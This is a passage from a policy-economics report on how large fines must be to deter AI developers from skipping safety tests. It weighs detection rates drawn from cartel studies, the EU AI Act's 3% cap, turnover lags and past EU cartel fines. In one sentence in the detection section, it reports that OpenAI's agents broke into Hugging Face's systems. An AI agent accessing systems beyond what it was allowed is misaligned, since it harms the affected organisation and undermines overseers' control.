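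The panel warned that an estimate of expected gain might be hard to defend in court. AI companies tend to write forecasts for their boards and investors, though, and a regulator could ask for those written before the launch. Companies would learn to be careful about what they wrote, but a company that plays down the value of an early launch also makes itself less attractive to investors.

### How often do regulators catch violators?

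Until at least 2005, EPA penalties did not account for the chance of detection, which the panel considered an important gap. The panel suggested dividing the basic fine by a rough estimate of that chance for each type of violation, rather than calculating it for every case. It also described two ways to make the estimate.

The first method uses the time until capture. If the authorities catch 15% of continuing violators each year, they take nearly seven years on average to find a violation, so the length of known violations gives an idea of the detection rate. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, applied this method to American cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. They put the chance of getting caught in any one year at no more than 13% to 17%. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, estimated it at about 13% for Europe.

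These are yearly figures, while the example firm's 40% is the chance that it is ever punished for skipping the step. At 15% a year, the chance of getting caught is 28% over two years and 39% over three. For AI, the overall chance depends heavily on how long the evidence lasts. If a company replaces its model after a year and deletes the test records, the regulator may have only that year to find out.

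Bryant and Eckard's range is an upper limit because the data come only from cartels that the authorities caught. Suppose that each year the authorities catch 10% of cartels and another 10% break up on their own. The cartels they catch will have lasted five years on average, because the others drop out of the data. An economist who looked only at those cases would conclude that the authorities catch 20% a year, twice the true rate. A regulator that accepted that figure would set the fine at half of what it should be. The estimate also rises because the data leave out cartels that hide well enough never to be caught.

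The second method comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist tags some, releases them and sees what share of a later catch has tags. A regulator can do something similar with two sources of information. Suppose inspectors find 20 violations and whistleblowers report ten, four of which the inspectors had already found. The inspectors seem to find about 40% of violations, which suggests a total of 50. Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, used this kind of method on European cartels and concluded that the authorities discovered fewer than a fifth of the firms involved. The method works only if the two sources are independent. If inspectors and whistleblowers both tend to notice the most careless firms, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and the regulator again overestimates the share of violations it detects.

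Random audits avoid most of this bias, because the regulator chooses firms without knowing whether they have done anything wrong. Tax authorities audit some returns at random for the same reason. But there are so few advanced AI developers that the results would be imprecise. If a regulator audited 20 releases and found two violations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%.

### Detection in AI

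AI regulators have so far punished too few safety violations for anyone to make estimates like those for cartels. They can only consider how a violation might be discovered, and most of the ways depend on the firm or its staff.

Some AI harms are easy to detect because a victim can report them, as Hugging Face could when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A skipped test has no victim unless something goes wrong, which in the example happens only one time in a thousand. The EPA Science Advisory Board panel expected the authorities to detect extremely harmful violations almost every time and less harmful ones less often. The authorities would probably detect an AI catastrophe too, but they would usually miss the decision that led to it.

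Firms' disclosures help most when they are specific. If a company publishes a list of the tests it runs before each release, a regulator can ask for the results, and an employee can recognise a false claim. A promise to test "appropriately" gives them little to check. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and the EU's AI Act has a similar duty for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties reveal incidents, but a firm that skipped a test may have no incident to report. They also rely on the firm to notice what happened and classify it honestly.

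Audits can find a skipped test before any harm occurs, if the auditor knows what to look for. Bova and colleagues note that auditors may miss malpractice because they lack time or staff, or because they failed to anticipate the risks of the newest models. More money should help with the lack of time and staff but may do little to help auditors anticipate new risks. If a regulator audits a quarter of releases at random and its auditors find 80% of the skipped tests in those releases, audits alone would detect 20% of all skipped tests.

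Whistleblowers can reveal violations that outsiders would not think to look for, because somebody inside the company usually knows that it skipped a test. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report serious dangers. How much whistleblowers add to detection will depend on how many people know about a violation, whether they trust the protection, and whether they own shares that would lose value if the company were fined. If whistleblowers also exposed 20% of violations, independently of other methods, the combined detection rate would be 36%. If the regulator then proved its case and imposed a fine for four out of five detected violations, the chance of punishment would be about 29%, and the smallest fine that deters the example firm would be about €1.4 billion.

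### Two models of AI enforcement

In Bova and colleagues' model, governments license private regulators to check AI companies. A regulator can pay for good testing tools, which give it a 60% chance of detecting unsafe development in the main settings, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see which option the regulator chose and then decide whether to be safe. The penalty is a forced slowdown instead of a fine, and in the main settings a company that is caught works at half the speed of a safe one.

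The researchers found that a mild penalty is enough when the detection rate is high, but a harsher one is needed when it is low. With the half-speed penalty, a detection rate of about 60% matched companies' choices most closely to what was best for society. Higher rates also stopped companies from taking risks that were worth taking. This was less of a concern when the researchers added large harms to outsiders, as an AI catastrophe would cause. The 60% figure follows from the model's settings and is not an estimate of how often real auditors would succeed. The researchers say that the real rate is unclear in advance, and that regulators might learn it too late to change course.

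They also found that paying regulators only for the violations they catch can backfire. Companies behave well while a good regulator is watching, so the regulator earns nothing and stops investing in its tools, and the companies then become unsafe again. The researchers recommend paying regulators all the time and taking the money back if they miss a violation. A year in which no violations are caught is therefore weak evidence about the chance of punishment, since it may mean either that good detection is deterring companies or that poor detection is missing their violations.

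*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead assumes perfect enforcement and studies how much companies invest in safety. One company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The firms bear the cost of accidents like bad legal advice, and both they and the supplier can pay for extra safety training. Higher fines for accidents increase total investment in safety, but they also reduce profits from using AI and so might slow its adoption.

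When firms do some of the safety training themselves, the model's formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose doubling safety training halves the accident rate. If fines then double what accidents cost them, the firms do 41% more safety training (a factor of √2), and the accident rate falls by 29%. Training increases by a smaller proportion than the cost of accidents because each further reduction in the accident rate costs more than the last.

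Slower adoption is not necessarily a loss. Tsoy's main measure of welfare omits the direct harm accidents do to consumers, so it understates the value of fines. The paper also excludes catastrophic risks, and its firms bear losses directly from their own accidents, whereas the example firm mostly endangers other people. Fines would have less effect if enforcement were imperfect.

### How much the estimates change the fine

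The table shows the smallest fine that would deter the example firm under different assumptions. The top row includes only the parts of the gain that are easiest to prove.

| Gain | 40% chance of punishment | 20% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €150 million | €375 million | €750 million | €1.5 billion |
| €400 million | €1 billion | €2 billion | €4 billion |
| €800 million | €2 billion | €4 billion | €8 billion |

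If the gain is €800 million instead of the €400 million the regulator estimated, the fine has to double from €1 billion to €2 billion. If the estimate of the gain is right but the chance of punishment is 10% instead of 40%, the fine has to rise to €4 billion. If the regulator wrongly assumed 40% and set the fine at €1 billion, the firm would pay only €100 million on average and keep €300 million of its gain.

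With both mistakes, the required fine is €8 billion, or 80% of the firm's turnover. Raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 20% would cut that to €4 billion, while raising it from 40% to 50% would lower the fine only from €2 billion to €1.6 billion. Better detection therefore lowers the required fine most where detection is poor, which is probably where most AI regulators are starting.

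## What can AI regulators fine today, and when is the cap too low?

The European Commission could fine the example firm at most €300 million for skipping the safety step. That is 3% of the firm's turnover, and less than a third of the €1 billion needed to deter the firm. Other European laws allow higher percentages, but they cover subjects such as privacy and online platforms, and would not normally apply to a skipped safety step. The American state laws use fixed amounts, which are far smaller.

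### The legal maximums

The AI Act has separate fines for models and for the products built on them. Article 101 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, and only the Commission can impose fines under it. Article 99 applies to AI systems, such as a recruitment tool, and national authorities mostly enforce it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a law firm's guide, describes three levels of fine under Article 99. The table compares them with the limits in other laws that an AI company might break.

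| Law | Conduct | Maximum fine | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaches by providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited uses of AI | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Most other duties for AI systems | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly in force |
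| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading the authorities | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Serious misuse of personal data | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| Digital Services Act | Breaches by large online platforms | 6% | In force |
| Digital Markets Act | Unfair conduct by dominant platforms | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences | In force |
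| UK Online Safety Act | Failure to protect users from harmful content | 10% or £18 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Breaches by large developers of advanced AI | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Breaches by large developers of advanced AI | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill in the US Senate | Breaches of proposed federal AI standards | $250,000 per violation per day | Not law |

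The fixed amount in Article 101 matters most to small developers, because 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million only once turnover passes €500 million. A model provider with a turnover of €20 million could be fined €15 million, or 75% of its annual revenue. Under Article 99, by contrast, the limit for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. If the same company broke one of the ordinary rules on AI systems, its maximum fine would be €600,000. With a 40% chance of punishment, that fine would deter it only from violations worth less than €240,000.

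California's limit of $1 million per violation would deter a developer with the same chance of punishment only if the violation earned the developer less than $400,000. New York lawmakers have proposed applying the RAISE Act's fines to each day a violation lasts. Under that bill, a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

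The federal bill, which Senator Mark Warner introduced with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026), also uses daily penalties, set at $250,000 (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). Daily penalties partly make up for slow detection, because a violation that goes unnoticed for longer leads to a larger penalty. But if we treat dollars and euros as equal, one violation would have to last 4,000 days, or almost 11 years, before the bill's penalties reached the €1 billion that the example firm would have to face. Under New York's proposal, penalties for a first violation would reach that amount in 1,000 days. Both times would be shorter if courts counted each unsafe release or false report separately.

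Neither proposal is close to becoming federal policy. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. A draft House bill would instead override state laws on AI development for three years, which might stop California and New York from imposing even their current fines.

### Enforcement so far

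The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties under the AI Act began. On 29 August its AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq (2026), a legal news service. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. A second set asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how models are monitored after release. The Commission has not named its recipients, but Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.

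The European Commission's questions about safety and evaluation are the most likely to expose a skipped test. A firm that skipped one has to admit it or mislead the Commission, and the Commission's text of Article 101 sets the same 3% limit on fines for skipping the test and for misleading the Commission. It is unclear whether the Commission could impose two fines of 3%. If it can, lying doubles the firm's maximum fine. If one limit covers both offences, a firm that already expects the maximum fine for skipping the test risks no further fine by lying.

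The Commission had apparently fined nobody under the AI Act by early December 2026, and its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that a first fine could take some time. It has enforced the Digital Services Act since April 2023 and has reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, counts only three companies fined: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The Commission tells critics that its decisions have to stand up in court and that it wants better services more than it wants fines. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta, their owner, promised changes. The chance of punishment can't be estimated from these figures, because some of the cases are still open and nobody knows how many violations the Commission missed.

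The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for another 38 people in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that an office this small should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She also expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

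The Commission faces political pressure not to fine American companies. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price." If companies think such threats make the Commission hesitate, they will expect a lower chance of punishment.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will not apply until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will not apply until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It carries the 7% maximum fine, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*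 (2026) reports, and national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement.

Relying on national authorities has caused problems before. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) describes a dispute over whether Meta's terms of service allowed it to use people's data for targeted advertising. Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises many of the American technology companies in Europe, at first accepted Meta's argument that they did. Regulators elsewhere objected, a European board overruled the Irish position, and Meta's fines totaled €390 million. Until the board intervened, the 4% maximum had no bearing on Meta's conduct because the responsible regulator considered that conduct legal. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving the Commission sole authority over them.

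### When a percentage is too low

Call the firm's turnover T and the cap c, written as a share of turnover. The largest possible fine is cT. A firm with a chance of punishment p expects to pay at most pcT, so no permitted fine can deter it when its gain G is larger than that. Dividing both sides by turnover gives the condition for a cap to fail:

G ÷ T > p × c

The example firm expects to pay at most 40% of 3% of its turnover, which is 1.2%, or €120 million. It gains 4% of turnover, or €400 million, by skipping the step, so it skips it and keeps at least €280 million on average.

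Better detection can't fix this when the firm's gain, as a share of turnover, is above the cap, because the firm profits even if the regulator catches and fines every violation. With a 3% cap, the example firm would still come out €100 million ahead if it were certain to be fined the maximum. The table applies each law's percentage to the same violation, as if every law covered it.

| Cap | Largest fine | Expected fine at a 40% chance | Lowest chance of punishment that deters |
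|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €300 million | €120 million | None is enough |
| 4% | €400 million | €160 million | 100% |
| 6% | €600 million | €240 million | 67% |
| 7% | €700 million | €280 million | 57% |
| 10% | €1 billion | €400 million | 40% |
| 20% | €2 billion | €800 million | 20% |

A 10% cap is just enough if the chance of punishment is 40%, the regulator never fines compliant firms by mistake, and it estimates the gain accurately. If the chance of punishment is 29%, as in the earlier illustration with audits and whistleblowers, the cap would have to be about 14%. If the chance is 40% but the regulator also fines one compliant firm in ten by mistake, the cap would have to be 13.3%. If the regulator bases the fine on twice the estimated gain to allow for errors, the fine at a 40% chance of punishment is €2 billion, which would need a cap of 20%.

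These figures also assume that the regulator always imposes the maximum, which it should not do. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and worse violations need to carry larger fines. If the fine for skipping a test were usually half the maximum, the cap would have to be 20% for the typical fine to reach €1 billion.

The 3% cap allows a fine of €125 million, which would cancel out what the example firm saved on tests and security. It does not allow the €375 million needed to also cancel out the firm's profits from launching early. So the cap can probably deter a company from cutting its safety budget but not from launching early to get ahead of a rival.

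Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". If a firm's gain from a violation equals 4% of its turnover, the Commission cannot impose a dissuasive fine without exceeding the 3% cap in the same article.

### The lag in turnover

The 3% applies to turnover "in the preceding financial year", but the article does not specify what event that year precedes. EU competition law uses almost the same phrase, which courts normally interpret as the last full business year before the decision to impose the fine. The Commission will probably read the AI Act the same way, though no case has tested this.

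A cap based on last year's turnover can be low relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 when it applied to list its shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). If the Commission had fined a company with those accounts in late 2026, the limit would have been 3% of the 2025 figure, or about $138 million, which is 0.8% of the revenue from the first half of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, so the largest possible fine would have been just over a day's revenue at that pace.

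Waiting would raise the limit. If revenue merely stayed at its second-quarter level for the rest of 2026, the year's total would be about $39 billion, and a regulator deciding in 2027 could impose a fine of up to $1.2 billion for the same violation. The lag therefore reduces the maximum fine most when the regulator decides quickly. The problem would be worse if a court decided that the relevant year was the one before the violation, because the limit for conduct in 2026 would then stay at $138 million however late the decision came.

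A firm that expects to grow should take its higher future cap into account. Suppose the example firm expects its turnover to reach €40 billion by the year that determines the cap. The cap would then be €1.2 billion and the expected fine €480 million, which is more than the gain. But if the firm pays the fine three years after it makes the gain, and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the expected fine is worth only €361 million to it today. That is less than the gain, so the firm still skips the step. The cap deters a declining firm even less. If the firm expects its turnover to halve, it also expects the largest fine it can face to halve, and it may be the most tempted to risk a dangerous release.

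The maximum fine can depend more on whose turnover is counted than on which year's. Freshfields reads the limit as a share of the whole group's turnover, although the wording of Article 101 refers only to the provider. If the example firm belonged to a group with a turnover of €100 billion, that reading would raise its maximum fine from €300 million to €3 billion. The expected fine would be €1.2 billion, three times the gain. Counting the group's turnover would also stop a large company from lowering its maximum fine by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. It would probably not raise the limit for independent developers whose backers hold only minority stakes. For example, Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic, but their sales would presumably not count towards its limit.

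### Gains that don't appear as revenue

Even up-to-date turnover can be a poor guide to what an AI company gains from breaking a rule, because much of the gain may first appear as a higher company value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The $138 million cap on fines was 0.014% of that. With a 40% chance of punishment, the expected fine would be $55 million, so a violation would have been profitable if it raised the company's value by as little as 0.006%.

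Most of this gap comes from the lag, since the May valuation was about 210 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue but only 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. If the cap were based on that annualized revenue, the violation would have to raise the company's value by about 0.06%, or $555 million, to be worthwhile. That is still a very small change, given that some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October.

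Owners keep the gain from a high valuation only if it lasts or they sell in time, but the company can turn that valuation into cash by issuing shares. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to pay the $138 million more than 900 times. For a company in that position, fines reach the legal cap long before they exceed what it can pay.

Private claims are not capped at a share of turnover. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 included $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a copyright suit brought by authors. The settlement was a third of the company's revenue for the year and 11 times the maximum fine that the AI Act would have allowed on that revenue. But only someone who has been harmed can bring such a claim, and skipping a safety test usually harms no one.

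The cap is least effective for a developer with no sales, which can be fined at most €15 million under Article 101 even if it has raised billions from investors and has a very capable model. Companies that give a product away to win users are in a similar position while the product brings in little revenue.

An economic model of cartels suggests that firms might plan around a penalty based on revenue. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) considers a cartel that expects a fine equal to some share of its sales. The fine works like a sales tax, at a rate equal to that share times the chance of punishment. The cartel can lower the fine by cutting its revenue, so it sells less at a higher price, and consumers pay even more than they would to an ordinary monopoly.

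A fine that always reaches a turnover cap has the same structure. For the example firm it amounts to a 1.2% tax, which is probably too small to affect prices much. If a product costs €40 to supply, its profit-maximising price is €70, and demand falls by one unit for each extra euro on the price, the tax raises that price by only about 24 cents. AI firms are more likely to respond by taking the gain in other forms, putting users and investment ahead of revenue, which many have good reasons to do anyway.

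### Are caps worth keeping?

One argument for a turnover cap is that it keeps fines in proportion to the company's size. A fixed fine of €50 million would ruin a start-up but be negligible for a company like Meta. Turnover is also easy to look up, while estimating the gain from a violation requires economists and internal documents. Larger companies also often gain more from the same violation, because an earlier launch brings in more money when a company has more customers.

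Turnover includes sales that have nothing to do with the violation. Bageri and colleagues point out that when a cap limits the fine, a company active in many markets can be fined more than one that sells only the product in question, even if both gained the same amount. They see no reason to treat the diversified company more harshly. In theory, companies might avoid new markets to keep their potential fines low, though they doubt that this happens often.

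Among AI developers, the maximum fine differs greatly between diversified companies and specialists. Meta develops general-purpose models but earns nearly all its money from advertising. Its 2025 revenue was more than $200 billion, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so the AI Act's 3% limit would allow a fine of over $6 billion if the whole group counts. For a specialist with Anthropic's revenue that year, the limit is $138 million. If each company gained $400 million by skipping the same test, a 40% chance of the maximum fine would be more than enough to deter Meta but would do little to deter the specialist. The cap is therefore weakest against companies that only develop AI, which include several of the most advanced developers.

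A regulator could try to offset this by inspecting specialists more often. Bageri and colleagues rejected that remedy for cartels because companies within one industry can differ in how diversified they are. It is more practical in AI, where there are few enough leading developers for a regulator to set an inspection rate for each. More frequent inspection still fails whenever the gain exceeds the cap, as it would for the specialist here.

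Profit margins create a similar distortion. In cartel cases, Bageri and colleagues found that fines based on sales weigh more heavily on companies with low profit margins, such as those at the end of a supply chain. The same applies to a turnover cap. Suppose a company builds a chatbot on another company's model, and each company has sales of €1 billion. The chatbot company makes a profit of €50 million, and the model's developer makes €400 million. The 3% limit is €30 million for both, which is 60% of the chatbot company's profit and 7.5% of the developer's, although the developer is better placed to make the model safe.

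Another argument for caps is that companies, lenders and insurers can plan more easily if they know the largest possible fine, especially when nobody can predict the usual one. Freshfields notes that Article 101 gives less detail than Article 99 about how to choose the amount. Companies can reduce their uncertainty within the limit by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, since the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not.

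Predictable fines help companies that want to comply, but they also help a company work out whether a violation would be profitable. A published formula based on the company's gain from the violation would also be predictable, at least to the company, which knows that gain better than anyone. Basing fines on turnover does not prevent disputes either. In 2011 a British tribunal greatly reduced the fines on a cartel of construction recruitment firms because it thought the competition authority had used the wrong measure of turnover.

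Legislators also set caps to avoid bankrupting companies, which can cost jobs and leave a market with fewer competitors. Bageri and colleagues draw on earlier work by Spagnolo and Paolo Buccirossi to give three replies:

- The threat of a ruinous fine may prevent violations in many other industries, which has to count against the loss of one competitor.
- An efficient bankruptcy can put the same business under new owners, who may be less inclined to break the law.
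- If regulators always spare companies that cannot pay, companies have a reason to take on debt and so make themselves unable to pay.

The second reply seems weaker for AI than for cartels, because a bankrupt developer still has to keep its models secure against theft, and its creditors may not want to spend money on that. Even so, the bankruptcy argument is a poor defence of the 3% figure. The example firm could pay €50 billion, so a fine of €1 billion would take 2% of that. If the aim is to keep companies solvent, a limit based on what they can pay would do so more accurately than one based on their sales.

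The best argument for a cap is that regulators make mistakes. Bageri and colleagues cite a model by Yannis Katsoulacos and David Ulph in which companies do not know whether the authority will judge their conduct harmful. The best fine in that model is sometimes zero, because any fine would discourage too much useful activity. Bageri and colleagues think this has little relevance to price-fixing cartels, which they assume do no good. It is more relevant to AI, where skipping a test is sometimes sensible.

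A cap is a crude protection against such mistakes, though. It limits fines for flagrant violations as much as for doubtful ones, and it lowers fines that are too high without raising those that are too low. Suppose the regulator is equally likely to put the example firm's gain at €200 million or €600 million. It would then set the fine at €500 million or €1.5 billion. The average of €1 billion still deters a firm that can't predict the error. A €1 billion cap cuts the higher fine, so the average falls to €750 million and the expected fine to €300 million, and the firm skips the step. If regulators' estimates are unreliable, a cap has to be well above the fine that would be right on average.

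Article 101 also protects providers in ways that do not have this effect. The Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent violations, and must first share the preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These protections would help a wrongly fined company more than a 3% limit, which still leaves the example firm exposed to a wrongful fine of up to €300 million.

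Bageri and colleagues would prefer to abolish caps on cartel fines. If that is politically impossible, they would link the cap to the profit from the violation or the harm to consumers, as American law does. For AI, a profit-based cap would have to use the gain from the violation rather than the company's overall profit. Anthropic made a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, so a cap set as a percentage of its profit would have been zero.

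## What do past fines show about capped penalties?

There are still too few AI fines to learn much from, so the best evidence on capped fines comes from other fields. The European Commission has long fined price-fixing cartels, with each firm's fine capped at 10% of its turnover, and has recently fined the largest technology companies too. Economists who studied the same cartel fines disagree about whether they were large enough to deter price-fixing. The cap reduced many of those fines, but recent fines on technology companies have been far below it.

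### Did Europe's cartel fines deter?

Combe and Monnier (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, compared fines with illegal gains in 64 European Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009. They estimated how much each cartel raised prices, how much extra profit this earned per year and how long the cartel lasted. They found the fines too low, whatever the chance of detection. At best, half were large enough to take back the extra profit, and only one was large enough to deter.

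Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2011) concluded in *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases* that at least 56% of the same 64 fines were large enough to deter. They did not have the underlying data, so they lowered the deterrence threshold on Combe and Monnier's graph to a tenth of its original level and counted the fines above it. The 56% is therefore a rough estimate, but we can check their reasons for lowering the threshold.

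Suppose a cartel earns an extra €10 million a year for six years, and the authorities have a 15% chance of catching it each year. The table shows the smallest fine that deters it under four methods.

| Method | Calculation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Combe and Monnier | Six years' profit ÷ one year's chance of detection (€60 million ÷ 0.15) | €400 million |
| Matching periods | Six years' profit ÷ six years' chance of detection (€60 million ÷ 0.62) | €96 million |
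| Allain and colleagues, 2013 | One year's profit ÷ one year's chance of detection (€10 million ÷ 0.15) | €67 million |
| Allain and colleagues, 2011 | One year's profit × 0.85 ÷ 0.15 | €57 million |

Combe and Monnier divided the profit from the cartel's whole life by the chance of catching it in a single year. A 15% annual chance of being caught becomes 62% over six years, so their method greatly understates the cartel's risk. Allain and colleagues instead assumed that members decide each year whether to continue. A cartel that continues until it is caught lasts 6.7 years on average and earns about €67 million, so a fine of that size cancels the profit. Their 2011 figure is slightly lower because it assumes that a member who breaks the agreement immediately escapes the risk of a fine.

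The two sides also disagreed about how much cartels raise prices, but most of their disagreement comes from the formula. Combe and Monnier assumed 20% for national cartels and 30% for international ones where they had no direct evidence. Allain and colleagues used 13%, from a study in which two of them had corrected earlier estimates for bias. For a six-year cartel that raised prices by 20%, Combe and Monnier's method gives a fine of 465% of one year's sales. Changing only the price increase to 13% reduces the fine to 279%, using only Allain and colleagues' formula reduces it to 66%, and making both changes reduces it to 40%.

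Allain and colleagues are right about the arithmetic, but their conclusion depends on a 15% annual detection rate, which is an upper limit based on cartels that the authorities caught. If 15% were the true rate, the authorities would catch most cartels that lasted six years. But Ormosi, using methods for counting fish, estimated that they discovered fewer than a fifth of the firms involved. A one-in-five chance over six years is about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the 2013 formula gives a fine of about €270 million, which is closer to Combe and Monnier's figure than to Allain and colleagues'. Combe and Monnier may therefore have been roughly right about the size of the fines needed, despite the error in their method.

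An AI regulator could make the same mistake. If it has a 15% chance each year of discovering a skipped test, and the evidence lasts three years, its total chance of discovering it is 39%. The smallest fine that deters the example firm is then about €1.04 billion. A regulator that treated 15% as the total chance would set the fine at €2.67 billion.

Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, repeated the test with their own data on 121 firms that the Commission fined between 2005 and 2010. They concluded that about 30% to 80% of the fines were large enough to deter, depending on the assumptions. In one set of estimates, the share was 83% if cartels raised prices by 5%, 58% if they raised them by 13%, and 33% if they raised them by 30%. Some fines were far above the level needed and others far below it. Where possible, the researchers used fines before any reductions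 for cooperation, so their results probably overstate how much firms expected to pay.

Another study, by the Brussels think tank Bruegel and summarized on VoxEU, compared each fine with the company's extra profit from the cartel, which did not require an estimate of the chance of detection. In 27 of 63 cases (43%), the fine was smaller than the extra profit, cautiously assuming that the cartel had raised prices by 15%. With a 30% price increase and customers who were less sensitive to price, the share rose to 81%. These companies would have profited from the cartel even if they had known that the Commission would catch them.

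By contrast, Allain and colleagues found in 2013 that 50% to 80% of fines took back at least the profit. The Bruegel study used the final fines and accounted for the years before companies paid them, which is closer to how a company would weigh the decision. But it could include only companies whose sales the Commission had published, and they may not be typical.

### How often did the cap reduce the fine?

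*An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* (Veljanovski, 2023) covers decisions on 46 cartels and 272 firms. The 10% cap reduced the fines of 54 firms, or about a fifth of the total if no firm appears twice. Ten firms received reductions because they could not afford to pay, so the cap reduced fines about five times as often as inability to pay did.

The Commission's formula shows why the cap matters so much for firms that sell mainly in one market. The Commission multiplies up to 30% of the firm's annual sales in the affected market by the number of years the cartel lasted, then adds 15% to 25% of one year's sales. Suppose a firm sells €100 million of one product a year and belonged to a cartel for six years. At 15% for the yearly part and 20% for the addition, the fine is €110 million. If the firm sells nothing else, the cap cuts the fine to €10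 million. If it also has €1 billion of sales in other markets, the cap is €110 million and doesn't reduce the fine.

Many reductions were probably much smaller than that. In a cartel of hydrogen peroxide makers, for example, the cap reduced Solexis's fine from €31 million to €25.6 million, according to Allain and colleagues. Veljanovski counted only cases where the cap was lower than the fine the Commission had calculated. If those fines were already too small to deter, the cap may have been too low in many more cases. The AI Act's limit for general-purpose models would have cut the fines further for any of the 54 firms that had a turnover above €150 million. Below that level, its €15 million alternative is higher than 10% of turnover.

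Other reductions had a larger effect on what firms paid. The Commission took €17.8 billion off fines for cartel members that confessed or settled, more than the €16.3 billion that firms paid. Five firms that reported their own cartels avoided a total of €5.75 billion in fines, and four of them would otherwise have received the largest fine in their cartel.

These reductions may still have improved deterrence overall, because the Commission relied entirely on whistleblowers to discover cartels. If offering leniency doubles the chance of punishment and halves the average fine, the expected fine stays the same. But whistleblowing would not work as well for AI. A cartel member can avoid a fine by reporting the others, whereas a developer that skips a safety test has no partner to report it. Its employees could report it, but they have no corporate fine to avoid by doing so. An AI regulator should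 therefore not expect to match the detection rates in cartel cases.

In about half of the cartels, the firms seem to have stopped colluding before the whistleblower came forward. This weakens Allain and colleagues' argument that a large enough fine pushes members to leave, because a firm that leaves can still be punished for what it has already done. But the risk of later exposure gives firms another reason not to join.

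Veljanovski classed only seven of the 272 firms as repeat offenders, and only two of those had a prior conviction. Fines may have deterred the firms that had paid them, but the Commission may also have failed to catch most repeat offences, so the low count is weak evidence about deterrence.

Delay also reduced the effect of the fines. Investigations took an average of 3.8 years from 2010 to 2016 and 5.5 years from 2017 to 2019. The Bruegel study estimated that a company would typically pay 10 to 20 years after deciding to join a cartel, by which time the managers responsible might have retired. Halving the length of investigations would have had the same effect as raising fines by about 10%.

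If the example firm paid its fine 5.5 years after skipping the step, and discounted future payments at 10% a year, a €1 billion fine would be equivalent to paying €592 million at the time it skipped the step. At a 40% chance of punishment, the expected cost would be €237 million, below the €400 million gain. The fine would have to be about €1.7 billion to deter the firm, which is more than even a 10% cap would allow.

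### Fines on technology companies

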